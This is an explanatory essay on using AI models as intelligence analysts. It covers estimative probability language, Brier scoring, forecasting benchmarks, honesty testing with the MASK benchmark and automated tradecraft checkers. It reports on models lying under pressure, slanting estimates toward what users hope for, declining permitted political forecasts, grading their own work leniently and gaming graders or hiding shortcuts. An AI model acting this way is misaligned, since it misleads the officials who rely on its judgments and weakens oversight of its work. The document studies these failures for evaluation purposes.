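The idea of standardizing the words for likelihood goes back to a misunderstanding in 1951. That March, a US national estimate concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet allies "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official was startled because he had assumed much lower odds.

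Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the estimate what odds they had in mind. Kent (1964) recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. They had agreed on the wording but not on the likelihood it expressed, and Kent wondered whether they had been doing this in every estimate for months.

Kent and a colleague drew up a chart of five probability bands, from "almost certain" to "almost certainly not", centered on 93, 75, 50, 30 and 7 percent. An earlier attempt had attached numbers to 11 phrases, but the distinctions were finer than the evidence could support. Kent kept "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and he wanted analysts never to write "serious possibility" or "distinct possibility".

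Some colleagues, whom Kent called the poets, thought this gave language a false precision. They also argued that many readers were poets too and would miss an exact meaning however carefully the analyst chose the word. Kent admitted that this was true and deplored it. According to the CIA's later note on the essay, the effort to quantify did not prevail. But ODNI's present scale gives analysts much of what Kent wanted. The UK government says that British Defence Intelligence developed a similar yardstick in the early 2000s.

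Readers can misunderstand words that express likelihood. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* describes a CIA survey that found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other terms. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report meant odds of about 30 percent and expected readers to understand "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favorable.

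Readers may also interpret a vague word to fit what they already believe. In research on a prediction market run inside the US intelligence community, people read intelligence reports and estimated the probabilities that the reports implied. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* found that these estimates strongly correlated with the readers' own forecasts. Persuasive reports could explain some of this correlation by moving readers toward their conclusions. But if the rest comes from readers' prior beliefs, an official who hopes for a quiet border can read "unlikely" as 5 percent even if nobody slanted the assessment.

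### Scoring a forecast

Nobody can tell from one event whether an analyst was right to call it "likely", so a reviewer has to check calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match outcomes across many forecasts.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures accuracy more broadly. For a stated probability q, the score is (q − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all forecasts, and lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and saying 50 percent every time scores 0.25.

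The Brier score rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. Suppose an analyst thinks an event has probability p but reports q. The event happens with probability p, for a score of (1 − q)², and otherwise the score is q². The analyst can therefore expect

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term, p(1 − p), doesn't depend on what the analyst reports. The term (q − p)² is smallest when q equals p, so any other report makes the expected score worse. An analyst who believes 70 percent and says so has an expected score of 0.21. Exaggerating to 90 percent or hedging to 50 percent raises it to 0.25.

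Statisticians call a rule with this property proper. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains that a proper rule gives forecasters an incentive to report their true beliefs, unlike a test that awards points only for right answers and so rewards guessing. A proper rule also penalizes flattery. If a model's honest estimate is 45 percent but it reports 70 percent to please the customer, its expected score gets worse by 0.0625. The rule can't correct a mistaken belief, though it will expose one over time.

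Suppose a model calls 20 events "likely" and 9 of them happen. That is 45 percent, well below the 55–80 percent band. If "likely" means the middle of the band, 67.5 percent, the Brier score is

(9 × 0.325² + 11 × 0.675²) / 20 ≈ 0.298

The model would have scored better by saying 50 percent every time. It looks overconfident, but 20 events are too few to be sure. If the events were independent and each had a 55 percent chance, a result of 9 or fewer would occur about a quarter of the time. If each had a 67.5 percent chance, that result would occur only 3 percent of the time. If the model made 200 such forecasts and 90 came true, bad luck would be an unlikely explanation even if each event had a 55 percent chance.

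Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. If 60 of 200 border crises end in an attack, a forecaster who gives every crisis a 30 percent chance is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a commander which border to reinforce. That forecaster's Brier score is 0.21. Another forecaster gives 90 percent to 50 of the crises, of which 45 end in an attack, and 10 percent to the other 150, of which 15 do. This forecaster is just as well calibrated but has a better Brier score of 0.09.

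The difference is discrimination, meaning how well a forecaster separates events that happen from those that don't. The Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = variance − discrimination + calibration error

Variance depends only on how often the events happen, and is 0.21 for both forecasters. Neither has any calibration error. The useful forecaster has a discrimination of 0.12, while the other has none.

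### How accurate human analysts are

Intelligence agencies rarely score the accuracy of their forecasts, but one Canadian unit did. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts included numerical probabilities in internal drafts, then removed these numbers from the finished reports. Outside experts judged whether the forecast events had happened.

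The analysts did very well. Their forecasts were on the correct side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases, with a Brier score of 0.074. Discrimination was 0.182 out of a possible 0.240, so the forecasts accounted for 76 percent of the variation in outcomes. The best political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock accounted for about 20 percent.

The analysts' main error was underconfidence, especially on difficult and important questions. Events they called 75 percent likely happened more than 75 percent of the time. But they made few forecasts between 40 and 60 percent, so they weren't simply playing it safe. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts who must defend their work to skeptical managers and customers learn to be cautious while still being informative. When Mandel and Barnes moved the forecasts toward the extremes, such as from 75 percent to 90, the typical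 calibration error fell from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. An agency would have to study its own record before doing the same, since the adjustment would make overconfident analysts' forecasts worse.

The analysts forecast what they thought worth writing about, and they may have done well partly because some of those events were easy to foresee. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found no support for the idea that easy topics explained most of their skill. It covered 2,013 forecasts expressed in words, which the researchers converted to numbers, and again found very good calibration with some underconfidence.

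Vague wording also limited what Mandel and Barnes could score. About 16 percent of the unit's unconditional forecasts had no number because the analysts used words such as "could" or "might". Of those with numbers, a fifth described the event too loosely for anyone to tell clearly whether it had happened. Counting the "could" and "might" forecasts as 50 percent worsened the overall score only to 0.097, so the good result doesn't depend on leaving them out.

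The case for numerical probabilities is partly that reviewers can score them and partly that readers can't misread them as badly as words. The Brier formula shows that the second benefit matters more to the customer. If an analyst reports a 40 percent estimate as "unlikely" and the reader takes that to mean 32.5 percent, the middle of ODNI's band, the expected score worsens by less than 0.006. If the reader takes it to mean 10 percent, the expected score worsens by 0.09, or 16 times as much.

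The UK government prefers words because most intelligence judgments don't come from quantitative data, and "55 percent" would look more precise than it is. This is a reasonable objection to single figures but a weak one to ranges. An agency could have software insert the range each time a term appears, as in "unlikely (20–45 percent)". The text would be a little ugly, but readers wouldn't have to remember a table.

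### What models mean by "unlikely"

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared the numbers that 19 models assigned to 11 probability words with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the words in the same order as people did, but generally gave them higher values. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 percent and people at about 37 percent. People also disagree with each other about this word. Some place it near zero and others near 50 percent.

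If a model uses "unlikely" for a higher probability than its reader does, the reader will underestimate the danger. Kent noticed a similar problem among people. An analyst who calls a 30 percent chance of something important "improbable" will probably sound more dismissive than intended.

The researchers also tested whether models were consistent with themselves. They gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and in a separate query asked what number that word meant. On average, GPT-5.5's answer was within 4.5 points of the original number and Claude Opus 4.5's was within 6.6. Several small models were off by more than 25 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time. Asking for an explanation usually made each model more consistent but increased disagreement between models. An agency that uses different models for drafting and checking could therefore get two interpretations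 of the same word.

Petridis and colleagues tested probability terms on their own, without ODNI's table in the prompt or a real question to answer. Including the table would probably remove much of the inconsistency. Having the model give a number and ordinary software choose the matching term would be safer still.

Errors in reading other people's reports are harder to fix. Petridis and colleagues describe earlier work in which models assigned a higher probability to a word such as "likely" when they independently treated the statement as true. People do this too, but the effect was substantially larger in models. A model that summarizes an allied service's report could therefore strengthen a claim that fits its training data and weaken one that does not. Customers often most need to see surprising reports without any weakening, so the summary should keep the original term and its range.

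### Whether models' probabilities match events

Petridis and colleagues cite earlier studies that give reasons for caution about the confidence that models state. Stated confidence was close to the maximum whether or not the answer was right, and the probabilities that models computed internally for their next words were a better guide to accuracy. But the models in those studies are now old, and answering factual questions differs from forecasting.

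The most relevant recent test is in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026). Models answered 287 yes-or-no questions as of July 1, 2026, in nine fields from finance to geopolitics, and could search only material published before that date. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, had a Brier score of about 0.17, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.18.

Their calibration differed much more. Wang and colleagues sorted each model's forecasts into ten groups by stated probability and averaged the gaps between those probabilities and the share of events that happened. The average gap was about 6 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Claude Opus 5.5. Some of this is chance, because 287 questions leave few in each group. Still, an agency that chose a model by accuracy alone could end up with probabilities that its customers shouldn't take literally.

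Brier scores are comparable only when forecasters answer the same questions, so comparing these scores with the Canadian analysts' 0.074 doesn't show that the analysts were better. Wang and colleagues often asked whether a figure would exceed its last published value, a question designed to have nearly even odds.

Preference training can damage calibration because raters choose between answers before they know whether a forecast will come true, so the reward reflects how convincing the forecast sounds. Research reviewed by Petridis and colleagues suggests that longer explanations make people more confident in a model's answer whether or not it is right. Raters who react the same way would reward forecasts for having persuasive explanations, even when the forecasts are no more accurate.

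The best-known direct measurement is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The probabilities GPT-4 assigned to multiple-choice answers differed from its accuracy by an average of about one percentage point before the training that included human feedback, and about seven afterwards. GPT-4 is long out of date, and OpenAI measured the model's internal probabilities rather than its wording. The result shows that such training can harm calibration, but not how much it harms current models.

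Developers can instead train a model on outcomes, using the Brier score as the reward. This encourages accurate probabilities, but it doesn't supply the knowledge needed to tell one case from another. Wang and colleagues included two models trained to give calibrated probabilities. These models scored about 0.26 and 0.25, no better than saying 50 percent every time. Neither could search for information, but the best general-purpose model scored about 0.20 under the same restriction.

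Intelligence agencies would also have too few outcomes to train a model on. Of the 3,881 judgments in the Canadian reports, a quarter explained events rather than predicting them, and 15 percent were conditional, such as judgments about what would happen if a leader died. A model trained on the rest might still be poorly calibrated when explaining why a leader did something.

### Forecasting against people

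AI forecasts are usually compared with those of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In autumn 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model on the institute's ForecastBench test, and projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

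Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the institute was comparing AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts collected in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute had listed the same caveat and planned a new round with people. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, raised another problem. On questions drawn from prediction markets, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price. Neither the superforecasters nor any of the 527 forecasters it had tested reliably beat that price, so a system could do well largely by repeating it.

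*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) avoids the outdated comparison by reporting on a live tournament, run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

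Together, these results are strong evidence that the best AI systems now forecast public events about as well as the best people. They may do worse on intelligence questions. In the test by Wang and colleagues, searching for information improved every model's overall accuracy but slightly lowered the models' average accuracy on geopolitics. Wang and colleagues suspect this happened because much of the coverage consisted of commentary and competing predictions. The test included only 15 geopolitical questions, so the result is only weak evidence. An agency could learn more by having models and analysts forecast the same events from the same classified files.

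### The duty to make difficult judgments

A developer worried about overconfidence can make a model hedge too much. If a model writes "an attack is possible, though much remains uncertain", nothing that happens could contradict it. Such a statement would break ICD 203's eighth rule, against avoiding difficult judgments. Under the same rule, analysts should be precise about how likely an event is, when it might happen and what form it would take, which lets reviewers check later whether they were right.

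In "The Lurking Weasel", a section of his essay, Kent describes how analysts escape this duty. "Serious possibility" sounds like a warning but commits the writer to nothing. A writer who uses "apparently" or "seemingly" doesn't say to whom something appears so. Readers can't tell how much weight to give a claim marked "reportedly" unless the writer describes the report. All these phrases are common in the prose that models learn from.

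The Brier score penalizes hedging. If a model's estimate of the chance of an attack is 80 percent but it reports 50 percent, its expected score worsens by 0.09. Reporting 80 percent when its estimate is 50 percent brings the same penalty. The two errors may not harm a customer equally. Mandel and Barnes think that underconfidence usually does less harm in intelligence than overconfidence. That is probably true when an analyst lowers an estimate from 80 percent to 70, but less so when a warning is too mild for anyone to act on.

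A program can flag "could", "might" and "possible" wherever a draft should give a likelihood, since none of them is on ODNI's scale. A model can also hedge in approved vocabulary by calling everything a "roughly even chance". Sometimes that is the honest answer, so the reviewer has to look at many forecasts together. If the events called even turn out to be a mix of near-certainties and near-impossibilities, the model or its instructions are at fault. Another common evasion is to describe three scenarios and leave the customer to choose. Requiring a probability for each scenario prevents this, and the probabilities must add up to 100 percent if the scenarios cover every outcome.

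Some models also decline to answer. In the test by Wang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol each gave no forecast for 22 or 23 of the 287 questions in two of the four test conditions, mostly because they declined political questions. Both answered all 287 in the other two conditions, so they were able to forecast the questions they had declined. A consumer product can reasonably avoid some political topics, but foreign politics is a large part of what intelligence customers ask about.

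The duty has limits. Kent thought some estimates were impossible and resented customers who used flattery and threats to get them anyway. When asked for the number and performance of missiles that a foreign government had not yet decided to build, analysts sometimes supplied figures but called them assumptions for planning. They once printed a warning in red across the tables in case someone separated the tables from the text. A model should also be able to give figures labeled as assumptions, provided it does so only when an estimate is impossible, not whenever a question is hard.

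### Confidence in the evidence

AI researchers generally use "confidence" to mean the probability that an answer is correct, which is a likelihood under ICD 203. American analysts use the word for the strength of the evidence behind a judgment. A developer's claim that a model has "well-calibrated confidence" therefore doesn't show whether the model can judge how strong its evidence is. The forecasting tests above don't measure that ability either.

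Suppose one analyst knows of two earlier military build-ups like the present one, one of which led to an attack. Another knows of 100, 50 of which did. Going by past frequency alone, both would put the chance of an attack at 50 percent. If they then learn of another build-up that ended in an attack, the first analyst's estimate rises to 67 percent, while the second's rises only to 50.5 percent. The first analyst should have reported low confidence in the original estimate, because a single new case could change it so much.

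The UK government says that confidence ratings can indicate how susceptible a judgment is to change, which suggests a test for AI models. A tester could prepare two files on the same border, one containing two conflicting reports and the other fifty reports, evenly split. A good model would give the same likelihood for both files but report higher confidence for the larger one, provided the fifty reports came from independent sources. The tester would then add one new report to each file and check whether the low-confidence estimate changed more. If the model wrote "moderate confidence" for both files, it would probably be imitating the style of an assessment.

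British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering three things, and a model is likely to find some easier than others:

- The information base is the most promising. A model can count the sources, note their age and check whether several reports trace back to one origin. Weighing them is harder. When Wang and colleagues asked whether India would launch a particular space mission by mid-September, two models relied on a launch window relayed on social media over more recent guidance from the head of the program. No launch took place.
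- Analytical rigor concerns how the analyst examined the information. A model's own account of this is weak evidence, since its written reasoning may leave out what produced the answer. A log of the searches it ran and the documents it opened is more reliable.
- Complexity and volatility concern the subject, such as how quickly a crisis is changing. A model can compare the case with similar ones, but it may miss a recent change that its sources don't cover.

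An agency could also measure how firm a judgment is without asking the model how sure it is. Running the same prompt many times shows how much the estimate varies, although a model can repeat a mistake consistently. Removing one source at a time is more informative. If the estimated chance of an attack falls from 70 to 40 percent without the agent's report, the analyst can tell the commander that the judgment depends heavily on one person. British analysts must also explain, where appropriate, what would raise their confidence, which here would be a second source on the army's intentions.

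## Whether meeting the standards shows that an AI analyst is honest

An AI model's drafts would pass review if they cited real documents, used ODNI's terms for likelihood and explained how firm the evidence was, but this wouldn't show that the model was honest. ICD 203 sets rules for documents, while honesty is a property of the writer. A model that reported its conclusion could produce the same page as one that had reached a different conclusion and hidden it.

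### Compliance, accuracy, trust and honesty

Four properties tend to blur together when people call an AI tool trustworthy:

- An assessment is compliant if it follows the analytic standards. A reviewer can judge much of this by reading it.
- It is accurate if its judgments turn out to be right, which for forecasts nobody can check until later.
- It is trusted if its readers are willing to act on it, which depends on the readers as well as the assessment.
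- The system that wrote it is honest if what it states matches what it internally represents as true.

An analyst who follows every rule may put the chance of a border attack at 30 percent, and the attack may still happen. A colleague who writes "they're coming" without any source may be right, and the commander may trust that colleague more next time. A model that reports 30 percent because it misread the evidence is mistaken but honest. A model that arrives at 70 percent but writes "unlikely" because the commander wants to send troops home is dishonest, even if no attack comes.

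Customers rely on trust because they can't check intelligence for themselves. Martin's *AI and Expertise* describes intelligence as a delegation in which decision-makers have an intelligence service observe and interpret for them. A commander can't inspect the other army's fuel depots, so confidence in an assessment of them has to come from something else, such as the agency's record or how professional the report looks.

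### Asking a model with and without pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) point out in *The MASK Benchmark* that AI developers often mistake tests of accuracy for tests of honesty. A model that knows more makes fewer mistakes, so it scores better on such a test even if it lies just as readily.

MASK measures accuracy and honesty separately. A model is accurate if it answers correctly when nobody pushes it either way, and it lies if it contradicts that answer under pressure. A model that wrongly thinks the US poverty rate in 2020 was below 5 percent, and says so under pressure too, is inaccurate but honest. A mistaken model that lies could state the truth by accident.

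The researchers collected 1,500 examples. For each, they asked the model a neutral question three times, and for yes-or-no facts they added two questions about related details. If the answers conflicted, they recorded that the model had no belief. They also gave it a prompt with a reason to lie, such as a request for a press statement that the truth would undermine. People wrote these prompts, because placeholder names like "ABC Company" can make a prompt look like a test. The prompts never claim that new evidence has appeared, since this might change the model's belief instead of giving it a reason to contradict that belief.

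A second model then converts each answer into a value for the fact in question, and ordinary code compares the values. The automatic verdicts matched the researchers' hand labels on 86 percent of 150 examples.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure. Three would be familiar in a government office: a request for statistics that don't exist, a half-written draft that already contains a falsehood, and an instruction to withhold a known fact from the person asking.

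Ten well-known models from early 2025 lied on 27 percent (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63 percent (Grok 2) of the examples. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. The models are long out of date, but the comparison still shows that accuracy can rise while willingness to state the facts falls. Ren and colleagues attribute the differences in honesty largely to developers' design choices and later training.

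They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside the role the prompt had given it, whether it had lied. Its answers agreed with their verdicts in 84 percent of cases. This supports the verdicts, but a model that admits a lie when asked does little to help an official who doesn't know to ask.

The honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so an evasive answer or a refusal counts the same as a truthful answer. No model gave a plainly honest answer in more than 46 percent of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 73 percent therefore includes at least 27 points for cases where it evaded the question or had no consistent belief. A model that refused every question would score 100 percent even though it broke ICD 203's rule against avoiding difficult judgments.

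### Recent results and their weak points

Later models differ widely in honesty. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives its own model a MASK honesty score of about 45 percent, similar to most of the other models tested, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 88 percent. A MASK-style experiment summarized in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) found that about 83 percent yielded to pressure, and concluded that neither size nor stronger reasoning guarantees honesty.

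Developers can improve the score by adjusting a model's internal activity as it writes. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), this raised a Llama model's honesty score from 54 percent to between 76 and 81 percent, depending on the method. The gains were smaller for made-up statistics, which is a problem for assessments that include figures.

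If the lie rate is the only measure, a model can look more honest without behaving better. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), one training method halved the rate at which two reasoning models lied about facts while playing a persona. One of the models also had low lie rates when trained with a variant of the method, but nearly a third of its reasoning under pressure never finished, and about a tenth of its replies answered a question it had invented.

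The labels have problems too. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compared MASK's verdicts with those of a model that read each whole transcript, and found low agreement. Transcripts that MASK marked honest often seemed to contain lies. In one example, an AI assistant works for a church whose staff know about rodents in the building. MASK checks only whether the reply contradicts the statement that the staff know, so a reply could mislead in another way and still pass. The paper accepts that this matters less for MASK's main purpose, comparing how prone different models are to lying.

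*Did you lie?* (2026) examined a different dataset, which labels a model as lying if it answers a hazardous science question correctly in a harmless setting and incorrectly in a harmful one. An AI reviewer disagreed with the answer key in 34 percent of the samples labeled as lies, so some of those "lies" may be correct answers.

A high score also doesn't mean that a model can't deceive. *Lies We Can See* (2026) tested 12 models in a game where a hidden imposter has to fool the other players. GPT-5 scored well on MASK, but as the imposter it still won about as often as average. Twelve models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result fits what MASK measures, which is reluctance to lie under particular pressures.

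Honesty is harder to test in intelligence work than with poverty statistics, partly because an analyst's judgment is usually a probability on which informed people differ. The MASK benchmark avoids such disputed questions. A tester would have to collect many estimates made under neutral conditions and many made under pressure, then check whether the gap between them is larger than the normal variation between runs.

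Analysts also sometimes write from a foreign leader's point of view, and a model that does so on request isn't lying to the person who asked. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) deals with role-play by defining a "default belief" as the answer the ordinary assistant gives consistently across five samples when it has no incentive to lie. The researchers then discard every question that the assistant gets wrong. This works for settled facts, but not for a forecast of a border attack next month, because nobody knows the right answer yet.

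Third, a user's wishes may change the model's conclusion itself. In the hospital experiment, models that knew what the user hoped for chose different methods and got different estimates. Such a model may never have believed the neutral estimate during that session, in which case its report didn't contradict its belief. Under MASK's definition, the report would still count as a lie if the model gives a consistent answer in neutral sessions. If it doesn't, MASK records no belief and excludes the case. The customer has received a slanted estimate either way.

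### Whether reviewers agree on what meets the standards

Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman argue in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* that faith in ICD 203 depends on three assumptions: that different people apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgments. They knew of no earlier controlled test of any of the three, although compliance should be easy to measure given reviewers' decades of experience with documents.

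ODNI's reviewers use a rating scale with about two pages of guidance for each of the nine tradecraft standards. On eight of the standards, they rate a product poor (0 points), fair (1), good (2) or excellent (3). Two raters agree on a score and a third checks it.

The rule on accurate judgments is the exception. Nobody knows whether a product's forecasts are right when it appears, so reviewers instead rate its judgments as unclear, conditioned or unconditioned. This is a sensible way to discourage hedging, but it measures how firmly analysts commit to their judgments. An analyst who writes "an attack is very likely this month" can get full marks for accuracy and still be wrong.

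In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) gave 15 humanities postgraduates with experience marking essays two hours of training and asked them to rate 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. The researchers left out the rule on explaining changes because the problems had no earlier assessments.

They measured agreement between raters as a reliability from 0 to 1, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between reports. A single rater's scores had a reliability of 0.37, which is poor by the usual convention. Averaging the scores of two raters raised it to 0.50, averaging three raised it to 0.61, which counts as good, and averaging all 15 raised it to 0.90.

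Averaging helps because one rater's quirks offset another's. If a single rater has reliability r, theory predicts that the average of k raters has

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For r = 0.37, this gives a reliability of about 0.64 for three raters and 0.90 for 15, close to what the researchers found. Dropping the rule on visuals raised the reliability of three raters about as much as doubling their number.

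Real reviewers have more experience than these raters, but real assessments are harder to judge than self-contained puzzles. Either way, ODNI's use of three people seems wise. If an agency has one busy manager check each AI draft, its measurement is much weaker.

The raters' complaints are more worrying than the numbers. They said the scale rewarded the presence of a feature more than its quality. One felt that it "rewarded just putting headings and separating information". Another said a report could score highly without answering the question. A writer who gave a probability with no explanation got a "fair", while one who explained it badly could score lower. Language models are very good at producing headings, labels and standard phrases, so a scale that rewards these will overrate their reports.

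If reviewers add up the marks on the eight graded rules, a report with no logic at all can still earn 21 of the 24 points. A minimum mark for logic and sourcing would prevent this. Checking the substance takes much longer, because a rater has to work out what the right alternatives are before judging whether the report considered them.

In their earlier study, Marcoci and colleagues found that basic training made raters more consistent and brought their scores closer to those of experienced evaluators. This supports the assumption that the standards measure some aspect of reasoning. However, the experienced evaluators came from the team that ran the project, and the results changed considerably when the researchers weighted the standards differently.

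The link from good reasoning to accurate judgments is the least certain. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that current tradecraft is only loosely grounded in the science of judgment, and that some practices may make analysis worse. The Canadian analysts' excellent forecasts show that careful intelligence work can be accurate, but the study of those forecasts didn't compare reports that met the standards with reports that didn't. This evidence doesn't establish that an AI model will forecast better if its drafts follow the rules more closely.

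### A scorecard for AI systems

In 2019, a government-backed team of officials and outside experts began turning the nine tradecraft standards into a checklist for software. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) presents the result, known as MAST. It rates an AI system from 0 to 3 on each standard, for a maximum of 27 points. For instance, a system that summarizes reports does well on separating information from judgment if it links each summary to its source reports.

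The paper includes three illustrative scorecards. A tool that matches chat messages to objects moving in a video gets 0 for alternatives, because it offers none, and 17 points overall. The researchers think this is acceptable for a tool that people use in real time. WATCHMAN, a platform that searches and combines many kinds of intelligence, gets 25.

Now that rules for documents have become rules for software, WATCHMAN earns full marks on two standards for reasons that don't involve checking its answers. It earns them for logic because it "uses high-order Bayesian methods", and for customer relevance because someone tailored it to users' needs. A model that learned what each official hoped to hear and catered to those hopes would also be tailored to its users.

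MAST also covers only one of ICD 203's five analytic standards, the fifth. It does not score objectivity or independence from political considerations, the standards that come closest to a ban on sycophancy. ODNI's rating scale for human products omits them too. Both scales are designed to examine tradecraft, but a reader who sees a score of 25 out of 27 could easily assume that someone had also checked for slant.

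### Higher scores, more trust and no clear gain in performance

In *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2024) tested MAST on 177 professionals. They built two tools, each in two versions, one with many features that MAST rewards and one with few. They randomly assigned each participant to a version.

The face-matching tool, Facewise, compared a passport-style photograph with one supposedly taken at an airport and indicated whether they showed the same person. The fuller version added a confidence score, an explanation and details about the training data. The researchers analyzed results from 146 airport security officers, 73 for each version.

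The other tool, READIT, grouped and summarized news articles about an imaginary city where terrorists were planning an attack. The researchers planted some articles that pointed to false leads. Analysts from the Department of Homeland Security had about an hour to identify the threat and write 250 words on it. The fuller version let them open the original articles and see how the software had grouped them. Only 23 analysts finished, 11 with the fuller version and 12 with the basic one.

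The table gives the average results. Effect size is the difference between the two versions divided by the typical spread of scores. An effect size of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Measure | Facewise: fuller / basic | Effect size | READIT: fuller / basic | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST rating (9–36) | 26.5 / 21.0 | 0.96 | 27.8 / 19.9 | 1.50 |
| Users' rating of accuracy (1–4) | 2.82 / 2.42 | 0.47 | 3.18 / 1.92 | 1.78 |
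| Trust | 4.62 / 4.18 | 0.39 | 5.11 / 4.42 | 0.68 |
| Performance of person and tool | 77% / 75% correct | 0.27 | 2.82 / 3.33 out of 5 | −0.28 |

Participants rated the fuller versions much higher on MAST and generally trusted them more, although the difference in trust was statistically significant only for Facewise. Neither difference in performance was significant. The analysts with the basic version of READIT wrote slightly better reports, but with so few people this could easily be chance.

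Users rated the fuller version of each tool as more accurate, apparently because it showed more of its workings, even though both versions used the same underlying algorithms. A model may likewise seem more accurate when it presents the same judgment with endnotes, alternatives and a confidence statement.

Simple arithmetic helps explain why extra trust did so little for performance. Suppose the tool is right with probability p. The officer accepts its answer with probability a when it is right and b when it is wrong. With only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one gives the right one, so the officer is correct with probability

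pa + (1 − p)(1 − b)

If more trust raises a and b by the same amount t, accuracy changes by t(2p − 1). In the researchers' tests on difficult faces, the algorithm was right about 56 percent of the time, so making officers ten percentage points more likely to accept its answers improves their accuracy by only 1.2 points. The gain is nine points for a tool that is right 95 percent of the time. If a tool is wrong more often than right, more trust lowers accuracy.

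Trust in a tool is most useful when it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Salehi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether participants' trust matched how well the tools performed.

Individual participants who trusted a tool more also tended to give it higher MAST ratings. Depending on the questionnaire, one measure accounted for 31 to 37 percent of the variation in the other for Facewise, and 58 to 61 percent for READIT. People may have trusted the tools because the tools met the standards, or rated them generously because they already trusted them. If flattery raises trust here too, as Cheng and colleagues found it did in conversations about personal conflicts, users could give a sycophantic system good marks for tradecraft. People who don't use the system should therefore score it, with its outputs and the source files in front of them.

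### AI models that check drafts

The CIA's planned AI coworkers would check drafts against tradecraft standards. Research suggests that models grade leniently, at least when the work is their own. In *Towards Automated Situation Awareness* (2025), two experts and several models graded AI-written reports for peacebuilding missions with the same questionnaire. The experts gave GPT-4o's reports 62 percent of the available points for relevance and completeness. GPT-4o gave its own reports 100 percent and a Llama model's reports 93 percent. Current models are much better, but an agency should still measure how far a checker's grades differ from experts' grades before relying on it.

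Cruder automatic measures can fail too. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looked at software that scores a summary by how closely its wording matches a reference text. In a pilot test, a sparse summary scored higher than a detailed one that analysts preferred.

Knowing the answer can also make a model worse at checking the reasoning behind it. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* found that reasoning models tend to accept invalid reasoning when the final answer is correct. When the researchers altered how a model internally represented the final answer, its verdict on the reasoning flipped. A checker that already considers an attack unlikely might therefore approve a weak argument for that conclusion. Intelligence reviewers must judge arguments before anyone knows the outcome, so they need to assess the reasoning separately from the conclusion.

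A more promising approach is to have software look for what a draft lacks. The intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, is developing such software in a program called REASON. According to IARPA's *REASON* page, the software points analysts to evidence they haven't considered and helps them determine which explanation has the strongest support. Analysts can then investigate its suggestions rather than stop because a draft received a passing grade.

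The risk grows if a developer uses the checker's scores to train the model that writes the drafts. Even when a developer only picks the highest-scoring of several drafts, the score tends to overstate that draft's quality, because high scores are partly luck. With a reliability of 0.37, a draft that one rater scores ten points above average is typically only about 3.7 points above average by the raters' shared standard.

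Unlike a lucky grade, a checker's consistent mistake recurs from draft to draft, so training can reinforce it. If the checker gives extra marks for a paragraph headed "Alternatives", training will produce such paragraphs whether or not they contain a serious alternative. Penalties on visible reasoning have already led models to hide their shortcuts, and a tradecraft grade could have a similar effect on finished prose.

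An agency can reduce the danger by keeping one set of checks out of training. It can also test the checker by introducing flaws into good drafts, such as by removing a source description or a contrary report, and counting how many it finds. A checker that caught 95 percent of missing labels but 20 percent of missing evidence would be useful only for checking labels.

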